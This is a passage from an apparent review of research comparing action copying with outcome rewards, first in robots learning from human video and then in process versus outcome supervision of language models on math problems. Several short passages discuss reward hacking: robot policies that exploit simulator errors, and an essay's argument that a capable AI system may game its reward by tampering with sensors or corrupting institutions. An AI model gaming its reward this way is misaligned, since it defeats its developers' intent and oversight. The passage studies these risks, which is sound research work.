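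Human2Sim2Robot's average success rate over the seven tasks was 67 points higher than replay's, 55 higher than object-aware replay's and 68 higher than behaviour cloning's. The paper prints these figures with a percent sign, but they are best read as percentage points. Replay failed at most of the tasks, so with a relative gain of 67%, Human2Sim2Robot would also have failed often. Lum and colleagues describe its success rates as much higher than that.

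Rewarding outcomes cannot account for all of the gains, because the copying methods had other disadvantages. Replay cannot react when something slips. The software that estimates the hand's pose from the video makes errors, especially when the object hides the fingers, and these errors affect all three copying methods. The cloned policy learned from artificial demonstrations that would often have failed if a robot had carried them out. The experiment shows that one video is much more useful as a source of rewards than of actions, but not how the method would compare with cloning from good recordings of the robot itself.

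### Rewarding the path instead of the final position

Lum and colleagues also changed parts of the method one at a time in a simulation of the task of tipping, lifting and racking the plate. These comparisons isolate the effect of the reward better than the real-robot trials do.

When the robot was rewarded only for bringing the plate close to its final pose in the rack, it got stuck. The plate is too large to grasp while it lies flat, so the robot has to tip it up against the fixed box first. The robot never explored the positions this requires, because they earn little reward for a long time. It kept trying to move the plate straight towards the rack, but struggled to pick it up. The robot also got stuck when the target moved smoothly from start to finish without following the person's path. Using only occasional points from that path worked, but training took longer and the robot moved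 jerkily from one target to the next.

This result shows that a broad target can make success harder to find, even though it gives the learner more ways to succeed. Following the whole path guided the robot to tip the plate first, a step it would have been unlikely to discover by trial and error.

Rewarding the whole path also has a drawback, because the path depends on what the person's hand required as well as on what the person wanted. A robot with a suction cup might be able to lift the plate directly, but it would earn more reward by tipping the plate up first, as the person did.

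The starting pose of the hand mattered too. The robot did much worse if its hand started in a default resting position, open and 5 cm above the plate, or in the right shape but 20 cm further away.

Adding a reward for following the person's fingertips throughout the task slowed learning, because the robot at first improved its finger tracking at the expense of the task. It did not improve the robot's final performance. Another variant, which replayed the person's converted movements and learned only small corrections to them, did far worse because those movements were too inaccurate.

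The robot solved the plate task differently from the person. The person raised the plate with the ring and little fingers before grasping it, while the robot tipped it up with its ring finger and then clamped it between its index and middle fingers.

Many of the remaining failures came from policies that exploited errors in the simulator, such as inaccurate friction on the table. These policies moved the simulated object correctly, but in ways that didn't work on the real one. This is a form of reward hacking, although the reward was measuring the right thing. Other failures occurred when the robot's hand hid the object from the camera.

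### X-Sim and the return to copying

*X-SIM* (Dan, Kedia and colleagues, 2025), released about a month later, is a similar system for a robot arm without a humanlike hand. It uses no information about the person's hand. It rewards the robot for moving its gripper near the object and for bringing the object closer to its next target position and orientation. The next target appears only when the robot has moved the object to the current one, so a slow robot can still follow the path.

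X-Sim then uses behaviour cloning. The first policy receives the exact position of every object in the simulator, which a real robot would not have. Dan and colleagues therefore record its successful attempts, render them as realistic images from different angles and in different lighting, and train a second policy to choose the same actions from the images alone. Copying avoids the embodiment gap here because the teacher is a simulated version of the same robot. An imitation gap remains because the second policy has less information than the first, but the images contain most of what it needs.

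The researchers tested five tasks on a real arm, including putting corn in a basket, placing a shoe on a rack and inserting a mug into a holder. They ran ten trials of each task and scored how far the robot got through it. One comparison method replayed the person's hand path relative to the object. It did well in a kitchen scene where the person's movements suited the robot, but did poorly on tabletop tasks where the robot could not make the same movements. X-Sim's advantage was more than 30% where the mismatch was greatest.

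On a task of turning and placing a letter-shaped object, X-Sim averaged 83.3% progress, compared with 43.3% for Human2Sim2Robot. Dan and colleagues attribute the gap to the final policies' inputs. Human2Sim2Robot requires the object's exact pose while it is running, and small tracking errors can put it in situations that weren't in its training. X-Sim uses ordinary colour images. The comparison therefore mostly reflects a difference in perception, and doesn't show that X-Sim has a better reward.

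Dan and colleagues also made a fairer comparison between X-Sim and copying. They trained a behaviour cloning policy on recordings of people operating the robot remotely, so the recorded actions suited the robot's body. In a task that involved placing a mustard bottle, this policy succeeded 70% of the time with ten minutes of recordings, while X-Sim succeeded 90% of the time with one minute of human video. Part of this advantage came from the simulator, which let X-Sim practise with the bottle in many positions that the videos did not show.

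### Putting contact and hand pose back into the reward

Several later systems reward the robot for more than the object's movement, using the person's hand as an extra guide. Rewarding only the object's movement can produce awkward grasps, and a hand with twenty joints can move in so many ways that the robot may never find a good grasp.

In *DexMan*, Hsieh, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid with two five-fingered hands from ordinary videos without depth information. The robot is rewarded for moving the object along its path in the video, for following the person's hand movements, and for contact. For contact, software finds the points on the object that the person's fingers and palm came close to. The reward rises as the matching parts of the robot's hand approach those points and falls if the back of the hand faces the object.

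Earlier systems rewarded a robot for touching the nearest surface of the object, and Hsieh and colleagues say the resulting policies often made trivial contacts that did not help with the task. If the hand movements estimated from a video are inaccurate, a policy may also learn to avoid touching the object, because it loses less reward that way.

Researchers tested DexMan on 50 real videos and 50 generated by Google's Veo 3 model. They also repeated the training without some parts of the reward.

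| Success rate in simulation | Full reward | Without the task reward | Without the contact reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real videos | 27.4% | 18.4% | 7.2% |
| Generated videos | 39.0% | 34.6% | 7.8% |

The task reward here appears to be the part for following the object. Removing it did surprisingly little harm, likely in part because DexMan learns corrections to the person's converted movements instead of starting from nothing, so those movements still carry a lot of information about the task. Without the contact reward, the robot rarely gripped the object firmly enough for the rest to matter.

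DexMan also shows how depending on the person's movements can go wrong. In one task, the robot had to lift a guitar, and it began correctly, with one hand on the guitar's body and the other under the neck. But it was smaller than the person in the video and had shorter arms, so the person's pose was awkward for it and it lost its grip.

*HandMimicX* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses much less of the person's movement. It takes the hand's shape, its position relative to the object and the regions in contact from the moment of first contact. The robot earns rewards for matching these and for moving the object to a series of target poses. The targets are random, so the policy learns to move the object anywhere, independently of the path in the video. Before learning a specific task, the robot practises on more than 3,200 other objects.

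In simulation, a trial succeeded if the robot moved the object through five random targets in a row. HandMimicX had an average success rate of 85.4% over eight tasks. Two earlier systems that reward object movement, Dex4D and SimToolReal, averaged 66.8% and 57.3%. Without the information about the person's hand, HandMimicX averaged 75.1%.

The benefit varied widely between objects. Success rose by about 20 percentage points with an umbrella, 17 with a spray bottle and 12 with a hammer, but barely changed with an eggplant and fell slightly with a bowl. A person's grasp seems most informative for objects with an obvious place to hold them, although the researchers didn't test this explanation. On a real arm and hand, the full system succeeded in 57 of 80 trials.

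Lum and colleagues found that rewarding hand tracking brought no lasting gain, but their robot already started each attempt near the person's hand pose, and the added reward was for following the fingertips throughout the task. HandMimicX instead uses the grasp itself, and DexMan's contact reward concerns where the hand touches the object. Together, the experiments suggest that robots benefit from knowing how to grasp an object, and much less from knowing how the person's hand moved afterwards.

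Hong and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation*, removed the need for a new demonstration of each object. They trained a network on existing recordings of people handling objects to predict how a hand and an object would move from a given starting position. They then rewarded the robot for following the predicted object and hand movements, touching the object with its thumb and at least one finger, and completing the task.

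Without the object reward, the robot needed far more practice on a grasping task. Removing the contact reward made training unstable and lowered the success rate. On hinged objects such as laptops and boxes, the full system averaged a 53% success rate on real robots. A version that replaced the two rewards for following predicted movements with one for reaching the object never succeeded.

The predictions helped less when the robot had to avoid an obstacle on its way to an object, because parts of the predicted hand movement ran into the obstacle. Hong and Zhang switched off the rewards for following the prediction wherever that happened and added a large penalty for touching the obstacle. Real robots succeeded 63% of the time with the predictions and 53% without them.

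### What these methods require

A rigid object has one position and one orientation, so its path is easy to describe and compare. A towel or a piece of dough has no single position or orientation, so an engineer would need another way to represent its state. Hong and Zhang's hinged objects require only slightly more description than rigid ones, since a laptop's pose adds just the angle of the lid to the position of the base. Human2Sim2Robot rewards the movement of only one object, so the method would need changes for a task such as laying a table.

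The tracking also has to be reliable. The depth camera misreads shiny objects, and symmetrical ones can look identical in different orientations. Human2Sim2Robot and X-Sim need a 3D scan of each object as well, which rules out most internet videos. DexMan reconstructs the objects from the video itself, but no one has shown its policies working on a physical robot.

All these systems practise in a simulator, and their real-world results depend on how well it reproduces weight, friction and contact. X-Sim uses default values for these properties and Human2Sim2Robot varies them at random, but neither measures them from the video. A robot with a different body also needs new training. Hong and Zhang got consistent results with three different robot hands, but they trained a separate policy for each. All three hands had several fingers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would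 work on a robot whose body differs much more from a human's.

Human2Sim2Robot learns a separate policy for each task and object, so a robot doing a hundred household jobs would need a hundred videos and a hundred training runs. Lum and colleagues suggest training a single policy that takes the object's shape and desired path as inputs. Other researchers have instead trained general-purpose robots to copy human hand motion from very large collections of video.

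## Robots trained to copy human hand motion

In Human2Sim2Robot, the robot did much better when rewarded for moving the object than when trained to copy the person's hand movements, but the movements it copied came from a single video with noisy hand tracking. Later work has tried copying with thousands of hours of varied data, and its results are the strongest evidence against always rewarding outcomes instead of copying actions when the teacher and the learner have different bodies.

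Most of these robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers pretrain the model on broad data, then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset for one robot or task. In both stages, it learns mainly by predicting recorded movements, as in behaviour cloning.

### A person as one more robot body

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) started with π0.5, a Physical Intelligence model that had already learned from many kinds of robot. People wore cameras on their heads and wrists while doing four household tasks, for three to five hours per task. Software tracked 17 points on each hand and calculated the position and orientation of a patch spanning the palm, middle finger and ring finger.

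The model learned to predict the path of that patch just as it predicts the path of a robot's gripper. The researchers added no special method for matching people to robots. Half of the fine-tuning data came from people, and the other half came from robots doing the most similar task in the company's recordings.

Each test included something that only the human videos had shown.

| Task | Shown only in human video | Score with robot data only | Score with human video added |
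|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two scores are success rates, the third is the share of objects put in the right place, and the last is sorting accuracy. Without the human videos, the robot put eggs into the two cartons more or less at random. Each score comes from only 20 to 40 trials.

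The benefit of human video depended on the model's pretraining. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models pretrained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the variety of scenes and tasks in their data for the target robots. Human video didn't help at 0% or 25%, but helped substantially at 75% and 100%. It helped even more when pretraining also included other kinds of robot. In the egg task, more pretraining alone did not teach the robot to sort by colour, but it made the robot better at learning this from human video.

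The proposed explanation is that more varied pretraining leads the model to represent human and robot data in similar ways. If it represents a hand holding an egg much as it represents a gripper holding an egg, what it learns about one can affect what it does with the other. The researchers plotted these representations, the lists of numbers into which the model converts what it sees, with t-SNE, a method that places similar lists close together on a flat map. The human and robot data formed separate groups when the model had little pretraining, and increasingly overlapped as the pretraining became more varied. But nobody changed the overlap while keeping the pretraining fixed, so this evidence is only a correlation, and the overlap could be a by-product of whatever makes the transfer work.

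### Human video compared with robot data

Kareer and colleagues also compared the human videos with similar amounts of data from the target robot. The human videos were nearly as useful for the eggs and the dresser, but much less useful for clearing the table, where human data alone scored 25% and the robot's own data scored 65%. Recordings from a different robot arm also helped with the table, but less than the target robot's data did.

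Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *HumanScale*. They pretrained one model on 5,000 hours of first-person human video and another of the same type on 5,000 hours of robot recordings. They fine-tuned both on 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks, then measured how well each predicted a robot's actions in recordings it had not seen.

On the 15 familiar tasks, the loss was similar after training on human video (0.0067) and robot data (0.0071). On 25 new tasks, it was about 20% lower with human video (0.0204 against 0.0254). The loss on new tasks kept falling with more human video but not with more robot data.

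The paper's abstract gives larger gains, but they compare pretraining on human video with no pretraining on either human or robot data. Loss was 24% lower with human video. On a real two-armed robot, the success rate rose by 52.5 percentage points with familiar objects (from 40% to 92.5%) and by 90 points with new ones (from 0% to 90%). Ma and colleagues did not report real-robot trials for the model pretrained on robot data, so its success rate could be between those of the other two models, or higher.

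Matching the two datasets by hours also gave human video more examples. The 100-hour human set had about 45,000 trajectories and the 100-hour robot set about 8,000, because people work faster and pause less. This comparison makes sense for an engineer deciding how to use recording time, but it doesn't show that one human example is as useful for training as one robot example. The researchers also kept the evaluation tasks out of the robot pretraining data, whereas videos of everyday life could easily include people doing similar things.

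In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used 20,854 hours of human video to train a robot with 22-joint hands. Average task completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71 as the human video increased from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. Each doubling of the data lowered the error in predicting human hand movements by about 0.002.

They then tried a robot whose body differed more from a human's, a Unitree G1 humanoid with shorter arms and three-fingered hands that had only seven joints each. It had to put a pen in a bin and plates in a rack. Pretraining on human data raised its success rate by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks. The comparison model was trained on the same G1 data without the human pretraining, so extra robot data cannot explain the gain.

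All these systems still needed robot data. Zheng and colleagues followed pretraining on 20,000 hours of human data with an intermediate stage that used 50 hours of human recordings and four hours of robot recordings, made with matching cameras. The 22-joint robot then learned to fold shirts from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, succeeding 88% of the time. Models that skipped either the large-scale human pretraining or the intermediate stage failed.

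### What the robots copy

All of these robots copy the path of a person's hand rather than the motion of each arm joint, and the robot's controller works out how to bend its own arm to follow that path. This avoids many of the differences between the human's body and the robot's. While a gripper holds an object firmly, moving the gripper along the hand's path also moves the object along that path, so copying the hand and rewarding the object's movement teach the robot nearly the same behavior.

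The two targets differ more when the robot has to grasp, release or push something. Kareer and colleagues found it hard to estimate from video how far a person's hand was open, so they left this out and used only robot data to teach the model when to open and close the gripper. Their results are therefore good evidence that hand paths transfer between bodies, but provide little evidence about whether grasps do.

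The human videos also mostly taught the egg-sorting robot where to put things. It could already pick up eggs and pack them. It learned which carton each colour belonged in from where the people's hands went, so in this case copying motion conveyed the intended outcome.

Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, found some evidence in simulation that more abstract descriptions of motion transfer better. They trained models to predict extra information alongside the robot's actions, such as boxes around the relevant objects or the path of the gripper across the camera image. The gripper's path helped most when the model moved to a new robot. When the gripper was missing from the earlier data, though, the model still performed much worse than one trained on the same robot from the start.

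Zheng and colleagues found a case where describing human hand motion in more detail during pretraining worked better. They compared using the wrist alone, the wrist and fingertips, and the wrist and the joint angles of a 22-joint robot hand. With the wrist alone, the robot did badly, often gripping tools too weakly or closing its hand too early. With fingertips added, results were inconsistent because small errors in fingertip position turned into implausible joint angles. Joint angles gave the most consistent results, but the comparison favoured them because the test robot had the same hand that defined those angles.

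*Contact Imitation Interface* (2026) tries copying the paths of the fingertip surfaces that touch the object. A separate controller then computes how to move the robot's wrist and fingers.

Researchers can also train a model to find the description itself. In latent-action pretraining, one network looks at two video frames a moment apart and compresses the change between them into a short code, the latent action. A second network reconstructs the later frame from the earlier frame and the code, so the code has to record what changed. A robot model can learn to predict these codes from videos of any body, and then needs only a small number of robot recordings to learn which of its own actions match them. The codes describe visible changes in the scene, so they fall somewhere between actions and outcomes.

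In *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos*, Hausdörfer, Minzenmay and colleagues (2026) trace this approach to two systems, LAPO and Genie, and say that a third, LAPA, brought it to robotics. They point out that one camera gives little information about movement towards or away from it. Adding a second camera during pretraining made it 17% easier to recover the robot's real actions from the codes. In simulation, pretraining with two cameras raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for one camera. On a real robot, pretraining on videos of a human hand raised the success rate by 20 points, although the benefit depended on the task.

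### Demonstrations too fast for the robot

The gripper on Christiano's block-stacking robot is too slow, and none of these descriptions of motion fixes that. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos*, had the same problem when they converted human demonstrations into training data for a simulated humanoid. Its gripper could not close as fast as the person's hand and still hold the object. In a task that involved moving corn from a sink to a plate, replaying the person's hand path worked in only one of six scenes. When the researchers made the robot wait 0.6 seconds before closing the gripper and take twice as long to close it, the replay worked in five of the six.

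This result supports copying if someone can correct the timing. But correcting the timing required knowing that the robot was supposed to end up holding the corn. The researchers also kept only the replays that succeeded, so the robot later learned to copy only actions that had already passed an outcome test.

The researchers also tested demonstrations that the robot could not keep up with. In their benchmark, the robot does a task with a human demonstration as a reference. They replayed the references at double speed during both fine-tuning and testing. They compared three kinds of pretraining. One used no human video, one trained the model to predict what happens next within each human video, and the third was their own method, WATCH. WATCH shows the model one person doing a task and trains it to predict another person's movements in a separate recording of the same task, often in a different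 place.

| Pretraining | Success with normal references | Success with double-speed references |
|---|---|---|
| No human video | 40.9% | 30.7% |
| Prediction within each video | 51.2% | 30.3% |
| WATCH | 68.3% | 54.1% |

Ordinary pretraining on human video lost all of its advantage at double speed, while WATCH kept most of its advantage. Park and colleagues conclude that WATCH helps a robot learn from references it cannot follow.

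Their other results suggest a less favourable reading. They also trained the WATCH model to work without a reference, and tested it on two of the benchmark's three levels of difficulty. It succeeded 90.8% of the time in familiar scenes and 47.1% with new objects and surroundings. With double-speed references it succeeded 84.2% and 36.5% of the time, so on these levels the robot did better with no demonstration than with one that was too fast.

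The robot's own training actions stayed at a speed it could manage, and only the references were faster, so it never had to copy an impossible movement. It had to work out what the person was doing and respond with its own movements, which is closer to inferring an outcome than to copying an action.

Engineers can instead change the demonstrations to suit the robot. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, found that when robots are trained on sped-up demonstrations, their success rate collapses at two to three times the original speed. Speeding up only the parts where the demonstrator had left some slack worked better. With this method, a simulated humanoid followed 71% of reference movements at 2.3 times their original speed, compared with 51% at twice the original speed when every part was sped up equally.

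Another option is for the robot to ignore demonstrated movements it can't perform. In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026), the robot uses its own experience to estimate which demonstrated movements it can perform, and learns from more of them as its abilities grow. This would not be enough for the block robot if every demonstration showed a fast stack, because the robot would never become able to copy the stacking itself.

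### Robots that improve by practising

Even a good copy is limited by its teacher. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used trial and error to improve a Physical Intelligence model that had already learned from demonstrations. Their method, RECAP, works with almost any task because the reward needs only a person's judgement of whether each attempt succeeded:

- 0 at the end of a successful attempt
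- a large penalty at the end of a failed one
- −1 for every other time step.

A successful attempt therefore earns more if it is quicker. A second network, V, learns to predict the total reward still to come from what the cameras show. The advantage of a series of actions measures how much better things went than V predicted:

A = (reward during the actions) + V(afterwards) − V(before)

Suppose V predicts −1,000 while a robot is folding a shirt, meaning about 1,000 steps remain. Fifty steps later, it predicts −940. The advantage is −50 − 940 + 1,000 = 10, so the robot is ten steps ahead of the first prediction.

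RECAP labels an action positive if its advantage is above a threshold and negative otherwise. The robot model then learns to predict all the recorded actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is in use, engineers set the label to positive. Much of the training is still action copying, but outcomes determine which actions the robot tries to reproduce.

On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Some of the practice data included corrections from a person who took over the controls. But for folding T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues used only the robots' own attempts, and two rounds of 300 attempts raised successes per hour by 50%. They doubt that corrections alone would achieve this, because a person who takes over can fix a large mistake but can't easily improve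 details such as overall speed.

The researchers also used practice to stop the robot from folding shirts with the collar facing down, which it often did. They counted a fold as a success only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

These results show that rewarding outcomes can help a robot improve on its demonstrations, but not that this method handles an embodiment gap better than copying does, because the robots practised with the bodies they already had. Practice also took a lot of human time, since people had to judge the attempts and reset the scene.

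The company's next model went back to copying on a larger scale. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained one general model on human demonstrations, failed attempts, human videos and recordings of robots that had improved through reinforcement learning. Labels recorded each attempt's speed, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and where the robot made mistakes, so an engineer can ask the model for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. On tasks such as making espresso, the model matched the specialised robots trained with reinforcement learning, without practising each task separately. Some of the robots it copied had already learned from outcomes, so copying them passed on the results of their practice.

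The model also folded a T-shirt using a robot that had never been trained on laundry, and it did as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts with that robot. This is further evidence that copying can work across different bodies. But the model can also take a subgoal image as input, a picture of how the scene should look in the near future. Given such an image, the robot chooses actions to reach a specified result, even though it learned those actions by copying.

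### What a fair comparison would need

No experiment in this section compares copying actions with rewarding outcomes under equal conditions. Kareer and colleagues compared copying with and without human video, and Ma and colleagues compared human and robot data, but all their robots learned by copying. Human2Sim2Robot compared an outcome reward with copying, but gave the copying methods poor data. RECAP added outcome rewards to a policy trained by copying, without changing the robot's body.

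A fair test would give both methods the same tasks, human videos and pretrained model. One group of robots would learn to follow the person's hand, and the other would earn a reward for what happened to the object. The reward-trained robots would need to practise, so the copying robots should get robot recordings that took as much human and machine time to make as that practice. Otherwise, the reward-trained robots could do better because they had more experience rather than a better training target.

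The researchers would also have to vary the embodiment gap, which *The Imitator Game* kept roughly fixed. They could run the same gripper at full, half and quarter speed, then remove a finger or shorten the arm. The existing evidence suggests that copying would work well while the robot can still follow the person's hand, especially when it only has to carry objects it already holds firmly. Outcome rewards should work better than copying once the robot needs a different grasp or a different order of steps, if it can discover them through practice. Nobody has measured how large the gap has to be for this to happen.

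## Rewarding results or rewarding steps in language models

Researchers have compared rewarding results with other kinds of training more directly in language models than in robots. A language model writes out its work, so researchers can give the same model feedback on either its final answer or each step. Most of these comparisons use math problems, where a program can check the answer against a key.

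### A right answer with a wrong step

Suppose 16 of a school's 64 pupils walk there, and a model has to work out the percentage. It writes this solution:

1. The share who walk is 16/64.
2. Cancel the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom, which leaves 1/4.
3. 1/4 is 25%, so the answer is 25%.

The answer is right, but step 2 is not a valid way to simplify a fraction. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, so this solution earns the full reward. Step 2 loses marks under process supervision, which gives feedback on each step. The same trick turns 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3.

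Researchers use the word "process" for several kinds of feedback. They may train the model to copy the steps in a person's solution, which is a form of action copying. They may check whether each step is correct, whether or not a person would have written it. In foresight approval, which the training method MONA uses, an overseer approves a step because it looks likely to help, before seeing where it leads.

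The table applies each kind to four possible versions of step 2, supposing that the person's own solution divided both numbers by 16.

| Possible step 2 | Same as the person's? | Correct? | Likely to help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide both numbers by 16 to get 1/4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halve both numbers to get 8/32 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Note that 64 is an even number | No | Yes | No |
| Cancel the 6s to get 1/4 | No | No | No |

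Papers on process supervision often mix these kinds of feedback, and some of their disagreements come from this.

### The case for supervising steps

In a 2022 essay for Ought, a research organisation then building an AI research assistant, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued that developers should supervise steps instead of outcomes. They favoured systems made of parts that people can understand, with each part trained to do its own job well. The alternative, end-to-end training, adjusts every part to improve one overall score.

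One of their reasons was that many important tasks have no visible outcome to reward. A developer can't wait decades to find out whether a forecast about a vaccine was right. People already trust some work without having seen similar work succeed. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

Stuhlmüller and Byun gave the example of reviewing research on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The system would search for studies and check whether each one covered similar people, was a randomised trial and had a low risk of bias. It would then discard the studies that failed and summarise the rest. A person can demonstrate or check each step without knowing the final answer. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected that if developers relied on outcomes instead, AI would improve fastest at tasks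 with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos, and more slowly at policy and long-term planning.

Their other reason was that a capable system may game the measure of its outcomes. Developers can't write down everything they want, so they reward a stand-in, such as a good rating. If a system can raise its rating more easily by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the task, training will eventually favour the tampering or corruption.

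Stuhlmüller and Byun admitted that competition favours rewarding outcomes. By any single measure, they wrote, "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training". Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, which end-to-end training replaced. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that a system made of understandable parts might reject changes that made it harder to understand. One reader asked why owners under pressure to improve results would build in such a rule. The reader thought lower cost was more likely to keep modular systems in use, since one general vision network could serve many different robot arms.

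### Experiments from 2022 and 2023

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of rewarding results and rewarding steps in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. For the second measure, people judged the steps in 200 solutions with right answers from each version of the model.

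One version of the model learned by copying human solutions. Another had five worked examples in its prompt but otherwise learned only from final answers. It generated 96 solutions to each problem, trained on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the process.

During testing, each model again wrote 96 solutions to every problem. The researchers then chose an answer by taking the most common one or by using a reward model, a separate network that scores solutions. An outcome-trained reward model learns to predict whether the final answer will be right, while a step-trained one learns to predict whether every step so far is correct. To provide the step labels, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions.

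| What the model learned from | How the researchers chose an answer | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
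| Scores from an outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Training on final answers produced almost as many right answers as copying human solutions, and it needed only a few characters of human-written text per problem instead of a whole solution. But more of those right answers came from solutions with wrong steps. In one, the model correctly worked out that a man used 6 face masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the number. The question asked about two days, so its answer of 12 was still right.

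The outcome-trained reward models behaved more like step checkers than the researchers had expected. Their predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels they were trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a network can recognise a valid step more easily than it can work out the answer itself. They warned that this agreement with step labels might not hold in other domains. Bad steps seldom lead to right answers in mathematics, but manipulating a user, for example, may well lead to a better rating.

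The step error rates are rough estimates. The 19.8% figure falls to 7.9% if both human raters must agree that a step is wrong, and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. For the model that copied human solutions, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which OpenAI first released in 2023, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) found a clearer advantage for step feedback on harder problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. The researchers mostly showed the labellers solutions with a wrong answer but a high score from the current reward model, because each one revealed a mistake the reward model was making.

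The step-trained reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. A solution with ten steps, each 98% likely to be correct, scores 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. If one of those steps is instead 20% likely to be correct, the score drops to about 0.17.

Lightman and colleagues tested the reward models by having them choose one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The step-trained reward model chose a right answer for 78.2% of the problems, and the outcome-trained one for 72.4%. The most common answer was right for 69.6%. The step-trained model also did better on recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 72.9% against 63.8%.

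The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both kinds of feedback. The large model trained on step feedback provided the labels in place of humans. Step feedback still did better with every amount of data tested. Outcome feedback worked better when it came from the large model than when it came from the answer key, because the large model could reject right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

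OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) called this result a negative alignment tax. An alignment tax is the performance that developers give up for a safer method, and here the method OpenAI considered safer also performed better. OpenAI added that nobody knew whether this would hold outside mathematics. Lightman and colleagues also used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions. They deliberately did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions, so that model had no opportunity to learn what kinds of steps would fool the reward models.

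Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *ToolComp*, found a similar advantage outside pure mathematics. Their test has 485 questions that a model must answer by combining tools such as a search engine, a calculator and Python. Step-trained reward models chose the right solution more often than outcome-trained ones, by 19% for solutions from a base model and 11% for solutions from a fine-tuned one. This experiment, too, only tested choosing among solutions. Annotators counted a step as correct if it was a reasonable action towards the answer, so their labels combine correctness with expected usefulness.

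### Training on final answers alone

In 2025, developers began turning to reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero without human solutions or feedback on individual steps. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek left out human solutions because it thought copying people's reasoning would limit the model to what people can do and keep it from finding better methods that people don't use.

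The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same question. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

where rᵢ is its reward. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question. Suppose four are right and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes everything in the right attempts more likely, including any wrong steps.

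If the model cancels the 6s in 16/64, it gets the right answer and training reinforces the trick. But if it cancels the 3s in 13/39, it gets the wrong answer and training discourages the trick. Over many problems, outcome rewards can remove an unreliable method without anyone identifying its flaw, but they can't remove a bad step that nearly always leads to a right answer.

On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The model's solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how.

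R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For its next model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples and a reward for the share of words in the right language. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result. The reward for right answers didn't cover how the model wrote its reasoning, so DeepSeek had to specify that separately.

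*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists DeepSeek's reasons for giving up the idea of rewarding steps. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a model as the judge also led to reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that DeepSeek needed step rewards less because a program can check answers in mathematics and coding. It also suggests that R1-Zero would not have learned to correct itself if step rewards had controlled its reasoning closely. This is plausible, since a model that loses reward for every wrong step is less likely to try an uncertain idea and then go back. But DeepSeek's results don't test this claim, because they include no matching model trained with step rewards.

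### What a learner can infer from a total

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that the difference in information between a final score and a score for each step can be smaller than it seems. In the paper's setting, a learner has n recorded trajectories of H steps each and knows the total reward for each trajectory, but not how much each step contributed.

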